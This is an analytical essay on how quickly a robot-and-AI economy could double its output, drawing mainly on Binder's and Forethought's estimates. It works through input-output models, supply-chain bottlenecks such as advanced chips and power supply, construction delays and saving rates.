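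A sole supplier can still be a problem later, because a firm without competitors may earn more by selling a few seals at a high price than by expanding. Hulten's theorem assumes competition, and Baqaee explains that when firms have market power, an industry's sales no longer measure what the economy would gain from more of its output. Robot makers could pay a second firm to enter the market, but that firm would first have to learn how to make the seal.

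Skill can also limit growth. Suppose a plant needs experienced engineers, and each of them can train one more every two years. Their number can at most double every two years, whatever the pay, so the industry can grow no faster than 0.35 per year. This limit should disappear once an AI has learned the skill, because its owners can copy the software. It would remain for any unwritten knowledge that the AI can learn only through practice in a real factory.

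A slow process delays output but need not limit growth, since the owner of a slow furnace can buy more furnaces. Rubber trees, for example, take about six years to yield latex. At growth of 0.8 per year, planting six years ahead multiplies the cost by e^4.8, or about 120, so natural rubber would rise from 0.1 percent of cost to 12 percent. Seal makers would switch to synthetic rubber long before the cost rose that far, as American industry did in the Second World War.

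### The argument over chips

Advanced chips combine several of these difficulties. A reader of Binder's first post told him they had thought doubling cutting-edge chip production would plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doing so every year with current technology could be tricky. On balance, the reader still thought chips were unlikely to prevent fast growth, but wanted to see an analysis.

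Binder replied that his post was about how fast an economy could grow with today's technology if its industries were already in the best proportions for growth. He argued that chips would be too small a share of capital in such an economy to be the bottleneck, even with pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that more production capacity could make up for long lead times. He was also sceptical of a chip bottleneck during the transition from today's economy, but said he had not investigated it in detail.

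Binder's figures support the first part of this answer. The servers and data centres that replace a worker cost about $3,300, and semiconductors make up roughly half of that, or $1,600. He puts total American capital at $34 trillion, or about $230,000 for each of some 150 million workers. The chips that replace a worker are therefore worth about 0.7 percent of the capital that a worker uses. Robots and other machines also contain chips, so the full share is somewhat higher.

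Even a long wait would be manageable at that share. If a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy grows at 0.8 per year, the multiplier is e^2.4, or about 11, which raises the share from 0.7 percent to nearly 8 percent.

But the share depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses the central estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker takes 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, the chips cost $160,000 per worker, more than two-thirds as much as all the other capital. Overbuilding or ordering years ahead would then be prohibitively expensive. Binder accepts that very high computing costs could slow growth considerably, but doesn't expect them to last, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

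The reader still questioned whether even a massive increase in spending could make up for the lead times in such a complex industry. The reader suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than at the first. That would be a headroom of about 16, in the terms used earlier.

The scale of construction makes this doubt reasonable. If plants take three years to build and the economy grows at 0.8 per year, the chip plants under construction at any moment must have ten times the capacity of those in operation. Chipmakers can build that many only if toolmakers can equip them. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. If ASML and its suppliers can't expand fast enough, more spending by chipmakers mostly raises the price of the machines.

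Another reader suggested that although lithography of that kind may be hard to expand quickly, production of older types of chips should be much easier to expand. Older chips do less computing for the same money and electricity. Binder's pessimistic case gives a rough idea of how that would affect growth. It assumes robots ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing per worker, and he finds that the economy would still double in just over two years, even if factories kept today's working hours.

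Advanced chips are therefore easier to replace than they first appear, if the central estimate of computing needs is roughly right. If that estimate is far too low, the outcome depends on how fast the makers of chip tools can expand, which neither Binder nor the readers estimated.

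## How the doubling time changes with the share of the chain that is counted

Published estimates of the doubling time range from about a month to two years. Much of the spread comes from differences in how much of its supply chain forecasters expect the robot economy to build. The shortest estimates cover only the robot. Longer ones add the factories that make it, and then the mines, power stations and roads those factories depend on.

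Several of these figures are payback times. A machine's payback time is how long it needs to produce as much as it cost to build. If the owner of one robot saves its earnings until they can buy a second, the doubling time equals the payback time. If the owner of a thousand robots spends the earnings on new robots as the money comes in, the new robots start earning sooner, and the doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time. The last column of the table multiplies the published figure by 0.693 wherever that figure is a payback time or a ratio of capital to output.

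| What the economy has to reproduce | Source | Published figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Robots at $30,000 each | Binder | payback in 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Robots at $100,000 each | Forethought | payback in 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Robots and their factories | Forethought | doubling in 1 to 2 years | 1 to 2 years |
| The capital of all manufacturing | Forethought | capital worth 2.1 years of output | 1.4 years |
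| All 398 sectors, at emergency hours | Binder | growth of 0.79 per year | 10.5 months |
| The same, with depletion and delays | Binder | 0.59 per year | 1.2 years |
| The same, with plants running every hour | Binder | 0.95 per year | 9 months |
| All sectors, with redesigned production methods | Binder | 1 to 2 per year | 4 to 8 months |

The doubling time doesn't rise steadily down the table, because the rows differ in more than the share of the chain they count. For example, Binder assumes that factories run nights and weekends, while the figure for manufacturing capital reflects today's working hours. The cleanest way to test the effect of that share is to vary it within a single model, and Binder has published such a comparison.

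### Robots on their own

Binder values a robot's work at $30 an hour. A robot working nearly all 8,760 hours of the year would produce about $260,000 of work, so a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks. He says a server pays for itself in about a week, although his figures ($425,000 to replace 130 workers who each cost $70,000 a year) come to 17 days. He uses these numbers to argue that replacing workers would cost little, not to forecast growth.

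Six weeks would be far too short as a forecast of the doubling time, because it assumes robots earn $30 an hour, which work is worth only while workers are scarce. On von Neumann's balanced path, every kind of capital earns the same return, equal to the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.79 per year, a $30,000 robot would earn about $24,000 a year plus enough to cover its wear, or roughly $3 an hour. The six-week figure measures how profitable the first robots would be for an owner who can sell their work to an economy with plenty of factories and few robots.

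Forethought's version starts from an American manual worker's $40,000 a year. It multiplies this by three because robots work day and night, and by two because an AI would direct them with the skill of the best workers. A $100,000 robot would then produce $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. The six-month doubling that Denain and Rivière observe in humanoid production also covers only part of the chain, since today's robot makers buy their steel and bearings from industries that have not had to expand to supply them.

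### Adding the factories

The $100,000 price of a robot includes part of the factory's cost, spread over the factory's lifetime. If a factory lasts ten years, the price of each year's robots includes about a tenth of its cost. But if the number of robots is to double in a year, the number of factories has to double too, and the price of that year's robots has to include the full cost of the new factories. Forethought therefore multiplies the factory part of the price by the factory's lifetime divided by the doubling time.

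The correction can be written as an equation. Let *T* be the doubling time in years and *f* the share of the robot's price that goes on factories. In *T* years a robot has to earn enough for one new robot and the factory space to build it, so in thousands of dollars

240*T* = 100(1 − *f*) + 100*f* × 10/*T*

The doubling time *T* is 1.1 years if factory cost makes up one-fifth of the price (*f* = 0.2), and 2.0 years if it makes up the entire price (*f* = 1). Forethought gives no value for *f*, but these results match its corrected range of one to two years. Even when the share is one-fifth, the doubling time is more than twice the original five months.

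Construction time supports the same conclusion. A new factory takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require builders to finish in weeks. Forethought expects a very large cost penalty for building that fast and almost none at a two-year doubling. It then cuts the time by up to half because AI would replace human planning and management, and arrives at a year or less. However, its appendix summary gives "a few years" while the main text gives about one year, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

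Forethought puts more weight on a second calculation, which compares what American manufacturing produces in a year with the capital it uses. The note gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion for 2022, but both must be in trillions. Private businesses already held $127 billion of structures, equipment and other fixed assets in 1925, according to FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, a table of official American data. Hotels and other accommodation alone held $579 billion in 2022, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The error doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio of capital to annual production, 2.1 years.

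Forethought converts the ratio to a doubling time of about two years, or 1.4 years if owners reinvest continuously. Wages are about half of production costs and robots would also cost money, but robot factories could run at night, and better management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. With these adjustments, Forethought's estimate is again a year or less.

This calculation covers the capital of factories but not of their suppliers. The $2.6 trillion is value added, which excludes what factories paid for ore and electricity. Applying the ratio to a whole robot economy assumes that mines and power stations produce as much per dollar of capital as factories do. Power stations probably produce less. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes power generation as very capital-intensive to expand.

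### Every sector at once

Binder's own calculation includes the suppliers. He solves the growth equation for the 398 sectors of the 2017 American input-output tables, plus one sector for robots and one for computing. He assumes that no technology improves beyond what is needed to replace workers. He revised the results on 9 May 2026 after making the robot and computing sectors more realistic, which lowered the growth rates somewhat.

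No official table has a column for humanoid robots, so Binder constructs one by mixing the materials used in four industries: 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. Binder also assumes that the plant that builds the robots resembles a car factory.

The doubling time depends heavily on how many hours a week plants run, since longer hours give more output from the same capital. The Census Bureau asks American manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, with no limits on hours but normal stops for maintenance. Binder calls this emergency utilisation. In his upper extreme, every plant runs nonstop, 168 hours a week.

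The next table gives his growth rates per year. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it and adds another.

| Cost added | Today's hours | Emergency hours | All 168 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
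| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Robots and computers are a small part of what has to grow, and including their cost lowers the emergency rate by only 0.06. In Binder's pessimistic case, where robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 1.5 years. The same increase would lengthen a robot's payback time at today's wages from six weeks to more than a year, so a forecast based only on payback would greatly overstate the effect of higher robot costs on growth.

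The row for ores and energy is the most doubtful. Binder doubles the capital that mines and wells need, and intends this to cover poorer deposits and the switch away from fossil fuels. But when he models the switch directly, emergency growth falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, even at the lower costs he projects for 2030. Those rates give doubling times of 1.4 and 1.5 years before any delays. He also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough. So 1.2 years looks optimistic for an economy that has given up fossil fuels and otherwise keeps today's methods.

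For delays, he assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders install the last materials just before a building opens, so the average wait is about half the construction time. Six months therefore means roughly a year of construction. A two-year wait for every structure, with no wait for equipment, lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.49.

Binder expects a real robot economy to fall between emergency hours and the full 168 hours a week. The upper figure is probably too high, partly because machines need maintenance. He also takes today's working week in mining (46 hours) and construction (40 hours) from an employment survey. The survey measures the average employee's hours, but many mines already run several shifts, so those mines have less idle time left to use than his figures imply. He also assumes that machines wear out at the same rate per year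 however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 0.025 per year lower at emergency hours and 0.09 lower at 168.

The last row assumes that households consume a little under half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest. This raises the doubling time at emergency hours to 2.2 years, which is longer than any of the physical obstacles makes it. How much people consume is a choice, though, and a country that saved more would soon outgrow its neighbours.

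Results for other industrial countries are similar. With 45-sector tables, free labour and today's hours, the rates for 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, and the United States matches the average at 0.54. Binder sets aside Ireland, where multinationals book profits from plants elsewhere, and Britain, where the capital data look faulty. He still gave a doubling time of about a year in a July 2026 interview, Forethought's *How Fast is Post-AGI Growth*, and in an article that August.

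### One sector against the whole system

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains the most direct test of how much scope matters. Binder calculates a separate payback time for each sector. For electricity, it is the time the power industry needs to generate all the electricity that went into building it, including what its suppliers used. The calculation leaves out the new machines and buildings those suppliers would need to expand. One divided by the payback time is the fastest growth rate the sector would allow if nothing else limited growth.

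He does this once for today's energy supply and once for an economy that has replaced fuels with electricity from large solar farms. He assumes that plants run at emergency hours and that there are no delays, and he leaves out the inputs that only human workers needed.

| Sector | Payback, today's energy | Growth allowed per year | Payback, solar | Growth allowed per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
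| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 88.6 |
| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 | 1.57 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 | 19 days | 19.0 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 | 10 days | 35.6 |
| Whole system | 10 months | 1.15 | 2.1 years | 0.48 |

With today's energy supply, oil and gas is the slowest sector. If it were the only limit on growth, the economy could double in 28 days. With every sector included, doubling takes seven months, nearly eight times as long.

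Binder then makes all energy free in the model, which removes the two slowest sectors. Growth rises to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every 5.5 months. Perfecting the slowest sector therefore shortens the doubling time by less than two months. If the slowest remaining sector, machine tools, alone determined growth, the rate would be 12.6 per year, a doubling every 20 days.

An invented economy of ten industries shows why. Each industry holds a dollar of capital for every dollar of yearly output, and that capital consists of ten cents' worth of each industry's product. An industry that had to supply only its own ten cents could grow at 10 per year. But the other ninety cents' worth, which other industries make, has to grow as well, so the whole economy grows at 1 per year. If one product became free, growth would rise only to 1.11 per year. Machine-tool makers likewise use some machine tools,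 but most of their capital is buildings, vehicles, cranes and other goods that they don't make.

The example also shows why the figure of 9.0 should be read with caution. Splitting each of the ten industries into ten smaller ones would raise the growth that a single industry allows from 10 to 100 per year without changing the economy itself. Likewise, part of the gap between 28 days and seven months comes from dividing the American economy into 398 pieces. The seven-month figure doesn't depend on the number of pieces in this way. Neither does the result for free energy, because Binder removes every energy input at once.

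Solar power limits growth because making today's panels takes so much electricity. In Binder's tables, a solar power industry has to run for 1.57 years to generate the electricity used to build it. If that were the only limit, growth would be 0.64 per year, a doubling every 13 months. The whole system grows at 0.48 per year, a doubling every 17 months.

The ten industries can also reproduce this case if one of them needs $1.50 worth of its own product for each dollar of output, instead of ten cents' worth, and nothing else changes. That industry could grow at 0.67 per year on its own, and the whole economy grows at 0.62, so including the other nine lowers the rate only slightly. A single industry nearly determines the economy's growth rate when it uses a very large amount of its own product, but not when capital needs are spread over many industries that all supply one another.

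With today's energy supply, free energy raises growth by about 30 percent. In the solar economy it would presumably raise growth about threefold, from 0.48 to about the same 1.5, since the two economies differ mainly in where their power comes from. Engineers in the solar economy would be right to concentrate on panels, as the scarce-inputs argument recommends, but they would still have to expand everything else. The other sectors account for the difference between a doubling time of 13 months and one of 17, and they would set the growth rate once panels were easy to make.

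Binder's design for throwaway solar film would largely remove the electricity problem, and his estimates of its doubling time lengthen as he counts more of the chain, as the estimates for robots do. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission included, the film takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make the materials in the film, cables and batteries, which would let power supply double in a week. He then adds the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make them. This is small compared with the energy that goes into their output; making a year's aluminium in one smelting cell, for example, takes 24 times as much energy as making the cell. Even so, the doubling time rises to 13 days, and to 16 with time for building and processing. He presents this as a limit for energy alone, and thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be slower.

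### Redesigned production methods

All these results except the solar film are based on the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of his series, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow with methods that suit robots. He considers only techniques that exist or once did, and he now gives every sector its own delay, using the shortest building times shown to be possible.

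From a starting rate of 0.68 per year, removing the offices and services that exist for human workers brings growth to 0.88, a doubling time of nine and a half months. He then adds three less certain changes:

- AI managers bring average plants closer to the best ones. Within a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more from its inputs than the average plant. Binder counts roughly a third of the measured spread as something better management could close.
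- Builders make cheaper machines and structures that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years outlives a billionfold expansion, so nearly all of its working life comes when it is a negligible part of the whole.
- Factories use more robot labour and less other machinery, because he estimates that robots and computers replace a worker for about 8 percent of today's wage.

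Together the changes give 1.28 per year, or 1.41 if every kind of equipment can be made as cheaply as Binder thinks possible. The AI model Claude guessed those cost limits, and Binder says they are not based on measurements.

Separately, using production methods from older input-output tables raises the growth rate. The von Neumann growth rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947. Using old methods for only the most reliably comparable goods, and leaving out inputs for human workers, gives growth of 1.12 per year. Using them for all 97 comparable goods, with better management and cheaper equipment, gives 1.69 to 1.84 per year. The central range is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

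Most of this gain comes from needing less capital to make each input, rather than from a shorter list of inputs. The economy no longer has to reproduce the offices and services, but it still has to reproduce steel, machines, vehicles and power. A six-month estimate from this model therefore measures something quite different from a five-month estimate that leaves out the factories needed to build the robot.

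Delays limit how far such improvements can go. Suppose capital produces *k* times its own value each year, and new capital starts work only after a wait of *L* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* × e^(*gL*) = *k*

With a half-year delay, *k* = 1 gives growth of 0.70 per year. Making capital ten times as productive (*k* = 10) raises growth to 2.65 per year, less than four times as much. Binder's robot pays for itself in six weeks, which is equivalent to *k* = 8.7. A half-year delay would cut its growth rate from 8.7 to 2.5 per year and lengthen its doubling time from four weeks to over three months, even without counting the cost of a factory.

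### What a sector average can hide

The main objection to all these input-output results is that the tables group precision reducers with ordinary gears, and group thousands of other products in the same way. In the model, a buyer of reducers gets the average gear, made with the average amount of capital. The model in effect assumes that a plant can make any product in its sector.

Changing the number of sectors is one way to look for this kind of error. With free labour and today's hours, Binder finds growth of 0.54 per year for the United States with 45 sectors, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. With robots and computers included, at emergency hours, going from 71 to 398 sectors raises growth from 0.71 to 0.79. Estimated growth is faster with finer data, and he expects this trend to continue with still finer tables for other countries.

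The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A coarse table might put medicines and industrial resins in one chemical sector. A robot economy needs only the resins, but in the coarse table it has to buy the sector's average mix of products, so it has to expand drug laboratories too. In a finer table, resins are separate from medicines, so the robot economy can leave out the laboratories.

Splitting a sector can also lower the growth rate, if the economy needs the half that uses more capital. Suppose a gear sector holds an average of $2 of capital per dollar of yearly output. Half of its output is ordinary gears, which need $1, and the other half is precision reducers, which need $3. An economy that buys only ordinary gears could grow faster than the average suggests, and one that buys only reducers would grow more slowly. In the comparisons at 45, 71 and 398 sectors, splitting has raised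 the growth rate on balance so far. Those comparisons can't show whether it would rise or fall if statisticians split gears from reducers, and robots and machine tools probably use more than their share of the parts that are difficult to make.

Differences in the data also weaken the comparison. The 45-sector figure comes from a different set of statistics, with its own estimates of capital, so part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.57 may come from the data rather than the number of sectors. Binder has data on what 398 sectors buy from one another, but BEA reports capital holdings for only about 70 industries, so each smaller sector is given the figure for the larger group it belongs to. The finer table therefore has better information about materials but hardly any more about capital per dollar of output, which matters most for the growth rate.

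A single obscure seal with unusually expensive plants would add only days to the doubling time, as would tenfold overbuilding of seal plants, but a whole class of such products could add months. Suppose plants for precision parts make up 5 percent of the capital in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and cost five times as much as his averages imply. Total capital then rises by 20 percent, growth falls from 0.79 to about 0.66 per year, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to a little over a year. If the plants cost twenty times as much, the economy needs nearly twice the capital and takes about 1.7 years to double.

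Errors that large would matter, but they would still leave the doubling time closer to a year or two than to a month or a decade. The sector averages are much less useful for predicting when a particular part will run short, because a robot maker who needs reducers this year can't use spare capacity at a tractor gear plant.

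## The first doublings, starting from existing industry

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already makes the right goods in the right proportions. Today's industry makes far too many consumer goods and far too few machines and metals to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the share of American output that several sectors have now and the share they would have in the fastest-growing economy. The last column shows how many times a sector must double, on top of any growth in the economy as a whole, to reach its new share.

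| Sector | Share now | Share at fastest growth | Ratio | Extra doublings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 | 4.0 |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 | 3.5 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The shares are in today's dollars, and prices would change a great deal, so only the rough sizes matter.

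Robot builders can draw on spare capacity until the mix of industry changes. The argument that a robot economy must reproduce only its scarce inputs fits these years best, so their length matters.

### Growing from a seed

Binder first considers a simple case in which investors set up a robot economy beside the existing one. The robot economy reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate *g*. The old economy stays the same size, produces *Y* a year, and hands over a share *s* of that as investment. The robot economy's capital *K* then grows by

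d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

Starting from nothing, it reaches *K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1) after *t* years. Total output has doubled once the robot economy also produces *Y*, which takes capital worth *kY*, where *k* is the capital-output ratio. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

About 13 percent of American GDP goes into new buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder takes this share as a rough upper limit for *s*. With *s* = 0.13, *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. The second takes another 1.8 years and the third another 1.4, because the robot economy makes up a growing share of the total. The robot economy on its own would double every 1.2 years.

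The size of the seed matters little. If investors put in only 0.1 percent of GDP, a seed 130 times smaller, the first doubling takes 12.5 years, which is eight years longer. The growth rate matters much more, because *t* is roughly inversely proportional to it.

A ratio of *k* = 3 is cautious. To grow at 0.6 per year by reinvesting its own output, the robot economy must produce at least 60 cents of new capital a year for each dollar of capital it holds. That implies a *k* of at most 1.7, which would bring the first doubling forward to 3.6 years.

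The formula has a more serious weakness in the other direction, because it assumes investors can buy whatever the robot economy needs. If they tried to spend 13 percent of GDP mostly on machine tools and steelworks, they would be ordering from industries that make only 1 or 2 percent of output, and much of the money would just raise prices. A model has to track each of those industries separately to estimate how quickly they can expand.

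### A planner with 71 industries

Binder does this with the 2017 American tables, combined into 71 sectors because finding the best path for 398 would take too long to compute. At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build, subject to four limits.

- No sector can produce more than its installed plants allow, although the planner may leave plants idle.
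- The output of each product has to cover materials, replacements, household consumption and new plants.
- Household consumption and net exports stay at today's level, so all additional output goes into investment.
- The planner can let a building wear out but can't turn it back into steel and concrete.

Robots and computers do all the work from the first day, using 2017 production methods. The planner aims to finish with as much capital as possible, in the proportions of balanced growth.

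The choice of that aim has little effect on the answer, because a planner who wanted electricity or shoes at the end would follow nearly the same path for most of the way. This is a result of the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958. A turnpike is an American toll motorway. On a long drive between two villages, the fastest route usually goes to the motorway first, even if it lies in the wrong direction, and leaves it only near the end.

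In the economy of machines and structures, each needs the other, nothing wears out, and the fastest balanced growth is 1 per year, with equal numbers of both. Suppose a planner starts with one of each and wants as many machines as possible after five years, with half as many structures.

One plan is to reach two machines per structure as soon as possible and then keep that ratio. Reaching it takes 0.6 years, after which the shortage of structures limits growth to 0.625 per year. After five years, the economy has 31 machines and 16 structures. The other plan is to keep the numbers of machines and structures equal for 4.4 years and then make only machines for the last 0.6 years. It ends with 163 machines and 81 structures, about five times as many of each.

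Over a one-year plan, the second method would give just 16 percent more. The theorem is therefore a good guide to a decade of growth but a poor one to the first few months, when the best choice depends heavily on what the planner starts with and wants to have at the end.

No real economy has such a planner. Investors respond to prices, and Binder expects them to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, which would direct resources roughly where a planner would. His results show how fast the change could happen if almost everyone with money pursued growth. The person who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible, but that his analyses helped very little in judging how likely it was.

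### Machines in months, electricity in years

In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, take longest. The next table gives the years until utilities reach each multiple of today's output, and its last column gives the doubling time once growth is balanced.

| Case | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold | Balanced doubling time |
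|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Today's hours, free labour | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Today's hours, with robot and computing costs | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Emergency hours, with the same costs | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The cost of doubling a sector is roughly its size multiplied by the capital it needs per dollar of annual sales. Suppose machinery makers account for 1 percent of all sales and hold one dollar of capital per dollar of annual sales. Doubling their capacity takes capital worth 1 percent of a year's total sales. If power companies account for 2 percent of sales and hold four dollars of capital per dollar sold, doubling their capacity takes 8 percent of that total. These figures are invented, but utilities do start out large and need a lot of capital to expand.

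Power companies also have few customers they can drop, because the planner has to keep consumption at today's level, and that includes electricity for homes and shops. Machinery and metals output, by contrast, is now so small compared with what fast growth needs that even a large percentage increase takes few resources.

Everything uses energy, so Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. By that measure, the first doubling at today's hours takes more than three times as long as a doubling under balanced growth. The second takes 1.9 years and the third 1.5, by which time the economy is close to the fastest-growing mix. The eightfold increase takes nearly eight years in the model, compared with about four in a forecast based on the balanced rate alone.

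### What idle hours are worth

Running existing plants at emergency hours brings the first doubling of utilities forward by 1.9 years, the second by 2.4 and the third by 2.8. Most of the benefit comes before the first doubling, and each later doubling adds about half a year or less.

Longer hours give a one-time increase in output from existing plants. They also raise the growth rate afterwards, because every new plant runs longer too. In balanced growth, this second effect shortens each doubling by about four months. If it shortens the first doubling by roughly as much, the other year and a half of the reduction comes from using the idle hours of today's plants.

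Slack varies by industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Federal Reserve figures that put American mines at 85 percent of capacity, which leaves room for only 18 percent more output. Utilities have more slack, but still less than half a doubling, and they can use it only once.

Running factories for longer hours increases output without new plant, but it doesn't reduce the materials needed for each unit. A steelworks that makes twice as much steel by running at night still needs twice the ore and about twice the energy. If mines and power stations can't supply them, part of the steelworks' spare capacity can't be used. The planner's model accounts for this, unlike a simple list of industries and their idle hours, because it requires the output of each product to cover what every other sector uses.

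Night shifts also need workers. The emergency results assume complete automation from the start, when there are still few robots. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, which would make it worth running idle factories, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

Forethought goes further and argues that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over the manual work. Running existing plants during their idle hours could provide only a small part of that. Running every plant 168 hours a week a little more than doubles Binder's growth rate with free labour, which implies that the same plants make only a little more than twice as much. The rest of the tenfold rise would have to come from better methods or from new plants, which take steel, machines and time to build.

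### Twenty million robots

The robot population grows much faster than anything else in the model. It starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth at emergency hours. An increase from 20,000 robots to 20 million would be ten doublings, while utilities double about twice over the same four years.

Robots can multiply this early because they need little capital and power compared with what is already in use. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots cost $600 billion, less than 2 percent of the $34 trillion of capital that American industry uses. Each robot draws about one kilowatt, and its share of a data centre adds less than half a kilowatt. Together they would use under 30 gigawatts, or about 0.15 percent of the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Even in the fastest-growing mix, robot makers account for 1.4 percent of output and data centres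 for 0.5 percent.

These numbers depend on robot makers getting enough reducers and other scarce parts, which the model takes for granted.

Electricity supply hardly has to expand in the first five years to run the robots themselves, since 20 million of them could run on power that existing stations can already spare. But those robots are meant to build and operate mines, smelters and factories, which use far more electricity than the robots do. On the fastest path, utilities more than double within five years even at today's hours. A country that wants its whole industry to double therefore has to start building power stations at once, although a company that wants only to sell robots can ignore them for some time.

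### Taking the old economy apart

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Much of this is homes, shops, offices and hospitals, and a fast-growing economy needs relatively few of them. If builders could strip them for parts, the robot economy might not have to make as much from scratch.

To test this idea, Binder drops the rule against taking capital apart. The planner can demolish any sector's plants and recover a chosen fraction of the construction work, machinery and electronics in them. Binder counts a building recovered from a car factory as the same amount of new construction, whether the building is reused or scrapped for materials. Even an unrealistically high recovery fraction speeds up the growth of utilities by a few months at most.

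He gives two reasons. First, most existing capital makes things people still want, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. Second, most of the capital that looks excessive is housing and similar buildings, which are of little use for making factories even when empty. Houses can't hold heavy machinery such as rolling mills, and demolishing them yields only bricks, timber and some copper pipe.

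Binder also lets households postpone buying durable goods such as cars and refrigerators. Durable goods make up less than 2 percent of consumption, and the effect on the time to double is negligible.

This seems to conflict with Carl Shulman's idea of converting car factories to make robots, but he is mainly concerned with the first large waves of robots, and robots need few resources. A converted car plant could make a great many robots without adding much to the electricity supply. The fastest-growing economy also needs vehicle makers to produce more than three times their present share of output, so it can't convert all of their plants permanently.

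The old economy is therefore most useful if it keeps running. It supplies steel, power and machines while the new plants are under construction, but its existing buildings and equipment can replace little of what the robot economy has to build.

### How delays add up

In the model so far, new plants start work as soon as the planner pays for them. In balanced growth, the delay formula already applied to redesigned production methods also shows how much construction time slows growth. If capital produces its own value each year, the economy doubles every 0.69 years with no delay, every 0.99 years with a half-year delay and every 1.6 years with a two-year delay. The two-year delay adds less than one year to each doubling because plants begun earlier keep opening while new ones are being built.

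At the start there are no such earlier plants. In Binder's model, a half-year delay means no new capacity opens in the first six months. After that, delays add up along the supply chain. Suppose a new power station needs turbines from a plant that must expand first, and the turbine plant needs machine tools from another plant that must also expand. If each of the three projects takes half a year and starts only when the previous one finishes, the power station opens after a year and a half. Builders can overlap some of the work, for instance by laying foundations before the turbines arrive, but they can't install the turbines until the plant has made them.

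Delays on a single project add up too. A smelter's owner has to wait for the building, then for the furnaces, and then for workers or robots to bring the process up to normal operation. Binder later gives each sector its own delay, which is the time it takes to build something plus the time the buyer needs to start using it.

The next table combines delays with limits on saving, at emergency hours. Each cell gives the years until utilities double, with the years until they quadruple in brackets.

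| Share of GDP invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest rate tested | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

In the top row, a half-year delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling but only about half a year to the second. The increase in the first doubling is more than three times the delay, as one would expect if machine tools have to be made before turbine plants, and turbine plants before power stations.

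These delays are averages over everything the economy builds. As before, an average delay of half a year means about a year of construction. Binder considers an average of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for a robot economy that builds day and night. In his August 2026 article, he says electricity would double in about four years and again in another two, which agrees with the half-year column. If large power stations and factories kept taking two years to build, the one-year column would be the better guide, and the first doubling would take 5.5 to 7 years.

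### How much people save

Saving and investing more than about 70 percent of GDP doesn't bring the first doubling forward. The industries that make machines and buildings can't use the extra money, because they can expand only as quickly as they can equip new plants of their own.

At lower saving rates, saving does become a limit. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If they continued to do so, utilities would take just under six years to double, even with no delays. Raising the saving rate from 20 to 50 percent would shorten the doubling time by about three years, more than any plausible reuse of old buildings would.

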